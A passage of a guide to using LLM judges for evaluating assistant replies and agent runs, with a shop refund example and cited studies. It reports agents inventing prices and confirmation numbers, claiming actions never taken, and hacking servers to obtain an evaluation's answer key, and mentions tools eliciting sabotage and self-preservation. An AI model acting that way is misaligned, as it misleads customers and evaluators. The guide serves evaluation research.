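Both corrections assume that what the shop learned from its labels still holds for the replies it is measuring, but they differ in what has to stay the same.

Suppose the shop's random labels date from March, when 10% of replies failed, and the true rate has doubled to 20% by June. If the judge's error rates are unchanged, it now flags 20% of replies. The error-rate formula gives (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 20%, which matches the true rate. Prediction-powered inference subtracts March's gap of 2.5 points and gives 17.5%. The tuned version gives 13.9% because it relies more on the old expert rate. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate formula for this reason. It can use older labels as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed, but prediction-powered inference needs a fresh random sample.

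It may not do so with a different assistant. Suppose the candidate also fails on 10% of messages, but its style makes the judge flag 10% of its good replies instead of 5%. The judge then flags 17% of all its replies. If the shop corrects this with error rates measured on the current assistant, it gets 16%, and the candidate looks much worse than the current assistant, though the two are equally good.

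Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which sharing error rates made the result worse than no correction at all. Mistral Large judged answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
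| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The cause is the denominator, T − F, which statisticians call Youden's J. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Tuned prediction-powered inference was the only method to put Gemma clearly ahead, but even its interval missed the true difference.

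Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J with an interval, along with the difference between the two values. A large difference is a good reason not to share labels, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Even so, correcting both models with shared labels put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost equal. The shop should therefore label replies from each of its two assistants to compare them. It should also report whether the rates are corrected, which labels it used, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover.

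If the shop changes the judge's model or prompt, it can run the new judge on the replies it has already labelled and recalculate the error rates without new expert work, provided it hasn't used those labels to choose the new judge. If the rubric changes, the manager has to relabel the affected replies before anyone retests the judge.

Some changes are harder to notice, such as a provider's update to the judge or a new kind of customer question. Course material quoted in *Discord Channel Fetcher with Thread Support* recommends labelling a handful of new records regularly, such as every week, then recalculating the error rates and checking that their intervals are still narrow enough. Ten labels a week would reveal a judge that had stopped working, but the shop would have to pool several months of labels to see that false alarms had risen from 5% to 10%.

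### Finding out how a judge differs from people

Error rates don't explain why a judge and an expert disagree. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* introduces a statistical framework for testing a judge while also answering the question the judge was meant to help with, such as which assistant is better. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out the method, a Bayesian regression that predicts each grade from who gave it and which model wrote the output. Their main examples use scores from 1 to 10. For the shop's pass/fail grades, a simple version would be

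ln(P(fail) / P(pass)) = a + b × judge + c × candidate + d × judge × candidate

"Judge" is 1 if the LLM gave the grade and 0 if the expert did, and "candidate" is 1 for the candidate's replies and 0 for the current assistant's. The number b measures how much stricter the judge is than the expert on the current assistant, c measures how much more often the expert fails the candidate, and d measures any extra strictness the judge shows towards the candidate.

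In the earlier example, the expert fails 10% of each assistant's replies, while the judge flags 12.5% of the current assistant's and 17% of the candidate's. These rates give b = 0.25, c = 0 and d = 0.36. If the interval for d excludes zero, the shop shouldn't use one set of error rates for both assistants. d can also reveal a judge that favours its own model's replies.

The regression can also separate a consistent difference in severity from random noise. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha among human and LLM graders was below zero, which looks like severe disagreement. After Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average severity, alpha rose substantially. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better, but the humans had given higher scores than the LLMs. A team could fix this difference in severity with clearer anchors, while random disagreement would need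 a different remedy.

All the examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect, not how often real judges have these faults. Errors can also cancel out in an average. If the judge misses ten failures and wrongly flags ten good replies, it fails as many replies as the expert does and b is zero, so the shop still needs the true positive and false alarm rates.

### A judge used in alignment testing

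AI developers also use LLM judges to measure harmful tendencies in their models, so a wrong rate could affect a safety decision. Anthropic's tool Bloom generates scenarios to bring out a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or self-preservation, and runs them on the model under test. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

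*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compared its judge's scores with human scores. After designing the judge's prompts, the researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The prompts partly favoured these two models, because the researchers had studied both models' mistakes when refining the prompts.

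A rank correlation measures only how well two sets of scores agree in order, while Bloom's main result depends on how many scores reach 7. A more relevant comparison grouped the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups, and Gupta and colleagues found no systematic pattern in the few cases where one gave a low score and the other a high one.

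The sample is still too small to correct the published rates. The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, or about three each, so they can't show whether the judge is reliable on sabotage but unreliable on self-preservation. Even if the judge had wrongly flagged none of 20 harmless transcripts, its false alarm rate could be as high as 14%, which matters a great deal if the behaviour appears in only a few percent of transcripts. The error bars on Bloom's published results show how much the rate varied across three sets of scenarios, so they don't reflect mistakes the judge makes consistently in all three.

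Gupta and colleagues also tested the whole tool without relying on human scores. They gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways and checked whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary models. It did so for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences between models, but it doesn't show that a reported rate, such as 12%, is accurate.

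Anthropic has used a related tool, Petri, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. For the results in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every transcript. Anthropic advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute values depend on how many of the test scenarios could bring out the behaviour.

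## Grading each step of a long task, or only its outcome

Suppose the shop's assistant, which so far has only written replies, now handles refunds itself, using software tools to look up the order, read the policy, check whether the customer is eligible, arrange the refund and write to the customer. Each message or tool call is a step. A trajectory is the full record of the steps, including everything the tools returned.

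The easiest way to grade a run is to check its outcome, for example by querying the payment records for a $64 refund. But this check can't show where a failed run went wrong, how far it got, or whether a successful run broke a rule on the way.

### What the outcome leaves out

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and failures are independent and can't be repaired. The chance that the whole task succeeds is

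0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

For a 20-step task to succeed 95% of the time instead of two-thirds of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. An outcome check shows only that a third of runs fail. It doesn't show whether the failures are spread across all 20 steps or all come from one, and an engineer would fix those two problems very differently.

The check also treats all failures alike. Anthropic therefore recommends partial credit. For example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. If nearly every run fails, a team could improve its agent a great deal without changing the success rate.

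Successful runs can also contain problems. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for broken rules in runs that had passed τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Three models attempted each task four times, and a GPT-5 judge checked every run against six conditions. The agent had to obey the policy, describe it correctly, report data as the tools returned it, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

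| Agent | Shop: success | Shop: success, all conditions met | Airline: success | Airline: success, all conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one condition. Mistral beat Kimi in the shop when graded on outcomes alone, but came last when the conditions were included. Mistral often invented details such as prices and confirmation numbers, while GPT-5 sometimes promised an action and never carried it out.

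Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes the judge had flagged and confirmed the flag in about 95% of them. Since they checked only flagged errors, they can't say how many errors the judge missed.

Some broken rules matter more than others, though. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found at least one violation in 48 of them. One frequent violation was sending the user a message and calling a tool at the same time, which breaks the benchmark's protocol but doesn't necessarily affect the customer.

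*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a security incident at OpenAI as evidence that strong agents can hack third-party servers to get an evaluation's answer key. A grader that checks only the outcome would count the stolen answers as correct.

### Two runs don't share their steps

Pairwise comparison works for whole outputs because both respond to the same request, but individual steps rarely start from the same situation. If one assistant starts by looking up the order and another starts by asking the customer for a photo, they are in different situations from the second step on. By step 4, one may be arranging the refund while the other is still reading the policy, so comparing their fourth steps makes little sense.

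A team could instead pause a run, generate two possible next steps and compare them. This can help an agent choose its next action, but the preferred step may still be wrong. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier benchmark that used such pairs for mainly testing which text was better, not whether each action worked. To see what each step leads to, the team would have to restore the same starting conditions twice, whereas a direct grade doesn't need a matching step in another run.

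### From mathematics to agents

Researchers first graded steps in mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, summarises the early results. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues found that models could get about as many final answers right without feedback on individual steps as with it, but needed it to get the reasoning right. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on steps also trained better verifiers, models that check solutions. They released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions. ProcessBench followed with 3,400 cases that test whether a model can find the first wrong step.

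Agents' steps are harder to grade than lines of algebra. An error in algebra can be corrected in a later line, but some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Agents also have to explore, so a search that finds nothing may still have been sensible. Fan and colleagues therefore use three labels: +1 for a correct step that advances the task, 0 for a reasonable step that makes little difference, and −1 for an incorrect or harmful one.

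Two annotators independently applied these labels to each of 1,000 runs, which covered web research, tool use and customer service and contained 8,509 steps in total. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.77. They could see labels suggested by three models, which may have raised their agreement. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84% of steps.

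The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. Judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as correct. These steps can be hard to judge because the value of a search may not be clear until the agent uses the result.

The share of correct steps was a poor way to compare agents. The smallest agent, Qwen3 4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early. Suppose two agents each take three correct steps and then make the same mistake. One stops there and scores 3 out of 4, or 75%. The other continues for six more steps that depend on the mistake and scores 3 out of 10, or 30%. Comparing their first errors would show that both failed at the same step.

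### Planting faults in correct runs

A direct way to test a judge is to introduce one fault into a correct run and see whether the judge detects it. Mohammadi did this with a simulated support desk much like the shop's. A script handled each request correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility, refunding or escalating, and then replying. Mohammadi made 300 faulty versions, 50 for each of six types of fault, and mixed them with 100 clean runs.

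Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged: issuing a refund without checking eligibility, looking up the order again instead of reading the policy, requesting the policy for an invented product code, and refunding the wrong amount. The other two types were stopping too early and adding an invented promise to the reply.

The main test used Qwen2.5 14B as the judge in two ways. The reply-only judge saw the customer's request and the final reply. The step judge saw the whole run and was told to check each step.

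The reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs, including between 34% and 76% of the runs for each type of fault that left the reply unchanged. It can't have detected those faults, because its input was the same as for the clean run. It flagged those runs only because it also flagged many clean ones.

Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired difference = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

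This resembles the T − F of the previous section, except that it matches each fault to its own clean run. The results below give the percentage flagged, followed by the paired difference in percentage points:

| Runs | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, right refund or escalation (125) | 43% (0) | 100% (+100) |
| Reply unchanged, wrong refund (75) | 73% (0) | 100% (+100) |
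| Invented promise in the reply (50) | 50% (+16) | 18% (+18) |
| Stopped too early (50) | 100% (+66) | 96% (+96) |
| Clean runs (100) | 33% | 0% |

The raw rates also made some faults look easier to detect than others. The reply-only judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of 50 clean runs in which the assistant correctly escalated requests it couldn't approve. Faults that Mohammadi could plant only in refunds therefore had the highest raw detection rates, although the judge detected none of them.

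The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its long-run false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of its flags could be wrong.

The judge also missed most of the invented promises. It caught the invented voucher in all eight cases that had one, but only one of the 42 other promises. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the run. The judge went through all six steps and reported that the assistant had followed the procedure correctly. In most of its misses, it discussed the reply without checking it against the evidence.

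The instructions mattered as well as the input. When the same model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired difference on faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 100 points to 69. It still caught every unauthorised refund, but only 6 of the 50 cases where the assistant had looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.

Planted faults may also differ from the ones agents really make. Mohammadi also tested the judges on 60 requests that Qwen2.5 14B handled itself. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early, and passed the other 47. The step judge flagged 6 of the faulty runs and 4 of the passed runs. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the faulty runs and 18 of the passed runs. Its T − F was slightly higher, at 0.46 against 0.38, but 13 faulty runs are far too few to rank the judges. In the seven faulty runs that the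 step judge missed, the agent's last reply sounded as if it had resolved the request.

Qwen2.5 14B is small and old, so stronger judges may well catch the promises it missed. But no judge can distinguish two runs with the same request and reply if it sees nothing else.

### Which steps judges can grade

Wang and colleagues tested much stronger judges on agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which an agent had to complete in order. For every step, people recorded which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it.

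A second person labelled the same steps before seeing the first person's labels. The table compares their agreement with the best judge's, using the macro F1 measure from the HealthBench test, multiplied by 100:

| Label | Kappa between people | Human F1 | GPT-5.6-Sol F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.99 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Subgoal feasible | 0.85 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Step makes progress | 0.87 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
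| Step completes the subgoal | 0.94 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

GPT-5.6-Sol was nearly as good as humans at recognising when a subgoal was complete, but did far worse at judging feasibility and progress. Wang and colleagues suspect that these two labels are less clearly defined. For example, a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. If an agent adds a feature to a program and introduces a bug at the same time, judges could reasonably disagree about whether it made progress.

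Unclear definitions are probably only part of the explanation, because people still agreed closely on both labels. The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, also seems to have overestimated how often subgoals were feasible. People marked subgoals as infeasible 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the judge without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning. The extra reasoning may have led it to generate ways a subgoal could still be possible.

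This judge is therefore more reliable for measuring how far a run got than for explaining why it stalled. When it judged at the end of a run whether a subgoal had been completed, it was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. Judging all the tasks cost about $250, or under a dollar each, while a human annotator needed 5 to 20 hours per task.

For debugging, the judge also has to give the right reason. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had three professional annotators check 1,131 errors that LLM judges had flagged in customer service and coding runs:

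| Judge | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Even the better judges gave a poor reason for about a quarter of their flags, which could lead an engineer to look for the wrong bug. The annotators reviewed only flagged errors, so the percentages don't measure how many real errors each judge missed. Qwen3 flagged 248 steps and GPT-OSS with high reasoning flagged 430, so Qwen3 may have looked accurate partly because it flagged only the clearer cases.

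### The case against grading the path

Anthropic advises teams to be wary of checking that an agent followed a particular sequence of tool calls. Agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect, so it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the steps it took.

In Mohammadi's experiment, a rule that required the tools to be used in a fixed sequence caught all 50 runs that had looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy. It raised no false alarms on the scripted runs, because all the clean ones followed the same script. When a model handled the requests, however, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other checks.

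Labels that compare each step with a recorded human action have the same problem. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of web and phone tasks. Both datasets count a step as productive only if it matches the recording. The researchers had GPT-5.4 relabel the steps under a rule that also accepted harmless exploration and other valid routes. Depending on the dataset and the agent, GPT-5.4 changed 13% to 22% of all steps from unproductive to productive, and at most 7% in the other direction. Zeng and colleagues note that this doesn't show which labels are right. GPT-5.4 may have been too generous, but the recorded route is clearly not the only reasonable standard.

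Replacing the full recording with a few required milestones can still undercount useful steps if those leading up to a milestone get no credit. On a live version of the web tasks, crediting only the step that reached a milestone counted 13.7% of steps as productive. Zeng and colleagues instead counted every step up to the last milestone reached, which raised the share to between 26% and 30%. This method credits necessary preparation, but also any needless steps along the way.

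Outcome checks can be just as rigid. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks in which an agent took a legitimate alternative that the written criteria accepted, but failed the database comparison because it had changed a record. The problem arises when a grader accepts only one path or only one result.

### Conditions and subgoals instead of a script

The usual reply to this objection is to grade whether a run meets the required conditions and let the agent choose the rest of its steps. Similarly, Anthropic's example of a refund test requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The six conditions that Cao and colleagues used don't prescribe a sequence of steps either. An agent can read the policy before or after it reads the order, as long as it describes the policy correctly and acts within it.

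In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the whole run, with more weight on riskier omissions. A failure on one question shouldn't automatically cause failures on later ones. They tried this on 20 research tasks, including one that asked how many points Formula One drivers over 28 scored in a particular race.

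GPT-4.1 got the right answer and met 11 of the 12 requirements. It added up the points itself instead of using a code tool, which reduced its weighted score to 84 out of 100. GPT-4.1 mini picked the wrong drivers and got the wrong answer, but it followed the process more closely and scored 97, so a team that looked only at the process score would have preferred its answer.

The example also shows how a checklist can end up prescribing unnecessary steps. Adding five small numbers without a calculator does no harm if the total is right. A condition belongs on the list if breaking it could do harm even when the result is correct. An eligibility check before a refund belongs there, because a model that skips it will sooner or later pay someone who isn't entitled to the money.

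Subgoals are better suited to measuring progress, as long as their order comes from the task. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks in which each subgoal depended on the one before. The shop can't arrange a refund until it knows the price, so "order found" comes before "refund arranged". The assistant has no similar reason to read the policy before the order.

### A step rubric for the refund

The shop can adapt the three labels from Fan and colleagues and add its usual option for missing information:

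| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| Correct | The step is accurate and moves the request forward, or it repairs an earlier mistake. |
| Neutral | The step is reasonable but makes no real progress, such as a search with no results or a call to a tool that is down. |
| Wrong | The step misreads a result, breaks the policy, makes an unsupported claim, or repeats a failed action without changing anything. |
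| Cannot assess | Part of the record that the grader needs is missing. Name the part. |

It also needs a rule for steps that follow a mistake. Fan and colleagues mark every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. The shop can add one requirement, which is to name the step where the error began. A run for the cracked kettle might then look like this:

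| Step | What the assistant does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order and finds a $64 kettle, delivered twelve days ago | Correct |
| 2 | Searches the policy for "cracked lid" and finds nothing | Neutral |
| 3 | Opens the page on unwanted items and concludes that the customer pays the return postage | Wrong, new error |
| 4 | Registers the return as "customer pays postage" | Wrong, from step 3 |
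| 5 | Runs the eligibility check, which approves a full refund for damage | Correct |
| 6 | Arranges a $64 refund for when the kettle arrives | Correct |
| 7 | Tells the customer to post the kettle at their own cost | Wrong, from step 3 |

An outcome check on the refund would pass this run, but the step grades show that the assistant applied the wrong page of the policy at step 3. An engineer counting causes should count one error, because steps 4 and 7 only repeat it. A manager checking for harm to customers should look at step 7. If the assistant had found the right page at step 5 and corrected the return, step 5 would be correct and the customer would have lost nothing.

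If the grader judged each step separately, step 4 might pass, since it follows sensibly from the information the assistant had at the time. The evidence on which approach is more useful is mixed. Fan and colleagues had judges use step grades to help pick the best of eight attempts at research questions. Without the rule about dependent steps, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with one judge, but fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and from 58.5% to 52.8% with two others. These percentages all fit a test of 53 questions, so the first judge probably got two more questions right, and the others seven and three fewer. These differences are too small to settle which approach is more useful, and the experiment tested how well the grades help pick the best attempt, not how well they help find where an attempt went wrong.

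Besides the step grades, the shop should check a few conditions on the whole run:

| Condition | Grader |
|---|---|
| The eligibility check approved the refund before the assistant arranged it | Code |
| The refund equals the approved amount | Code |
| The return record names the right person to pay the postage | Code |
| Every promise and fact in the final reply has support in the policy or a tool result | LLM judge, in a separate call |

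The third condition catches the error at step 4 even if nobody grades the individual steps. The last condition has its own call because Mohammadi's step judge checked the procedure but missed invented promises. The shop can build that call from the refund judge it already has.

### What the judge has to see

A judge can apply this rubric only if it receives the complete run. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that their software for converting recorded runs into text for a judge left out every tool call. It copied the agent's messages and the tool results, but the recordings stored the calls in a separate field. Agents often call a tool without writing any message, so 53 of the 60 steps under test appeared blank.

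The judges' answers didn't make the fault obvious. When the text ended at the blank step, Claude Opus 5 usually answered that it couldn't decide. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank steps that were really errors, which on its own would have looked like good error detection, but it also flagged 22 of the 27 that were really correct.

The missing calls also distorted the study's main result. Xia and colleagues tested whether judges find more errors when they can see what happened after a step. With the calls missing, showing Claude Opus 5 the rest of the run added 15 flags on the 30 wrong steps and 2 on the 30 correct ones. With the calls restored, it added 2 flags on the wrong steps and none on the correct ones, so most of the apparent benefit of seeing later steps came from the missing calls.

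Two separately written checking programs had approved the files. The files also matched their recorded hashes (digital fingerprints), but a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the software recorded its hash, not that the file was complete to begin with. Xia and colleagues studied one system after finding the fault in it, so nobody knows how common such faults are.

They propose four tests that don't need a working judge. The shop could run them as follows:

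1. Convert a step that has a refund call but no message, and confirm that the tool's name, the amount and the order number appear in the text.
2. Break each requirement on purpose, for example by adding a tool result that no call produced, and confirm that the checks notice.
3. Make a check fail, and confirm that the software stops before anything reaches the judge.
4. Change a file after it has passed the checks, and confirm that the software refuses to use it.

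The shop also has to decide how much of the run to show the judge. If the shop wants to know why a run failed, the judge should see all of it, because only steps 4 and 7 reveal what the mistake at step 3 led to. A judge that has to stop the assistant before it makes a payment can use only what has happened so far. These are different tasks, so the shop should measure the judge's error rates on each.

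### When step grades are worth the cost

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 refunds a month in seven steps each. The shop can check the outcomes and most of the conditions with code at almost no cost, but grading every step takes 70,000 judgements a month. At the prices in the Japanese medical study, those would cost about $60 to $410. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the judge has to read much of the run to grade each step. Grading the whole run in one call would reduce this rereading.

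Human time is the larger burden. The annotators for *Counsel* needed about 20 minutes per customer service run to check only the steps that judges had flagged. At that speed, 100 runs take about 33 hours, and finding the errors that the judges missed would take longer.

Step grading is hard to justify for a short task when a reliable test can check the result and the agent can take any route and undo any mistake. If a program passes thorough tests in an isolated environment, it usually doesn't matter how many files the agent opened first. Step grading is much easier to justify for long tasks where runs fail at different points, and for hard tasks where most runs fail but some get much further than others. The case for it is strongest where an action can't be undone or a rule protects someone, as with payments and personal data, although code can often check those conditions without grading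 every step.

Step grades can also help a team choose between several attempts at the same task. Fan and colleagues tested two ways of choosing. One picked the first attempt that a judge predicted would succeed, and the other also used step grades. Adding step grades improved the results for all five judges, with a successful attempt chosen for about one to eight more of the 53 questions.

A sensible compromise for the shop is to check the outcome and the coded conditions on every run, and to use a step judge only on failed runs and a random sample of passing ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 runs fail and the sample is 300, the judge grades 1,300 runs instead of all 10,000. The shop needs the sample because a judge that grades only failed runs will miss any correct refund that the assistant reached by breaking a rule nobody thought to code. Before relying on the step grades, the shop should have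 two people label the same 30 or so runs. If they can't agree on which step went wrong, the shop should fix the definitions first and use only the outcome and the coded conditions in the meantime.
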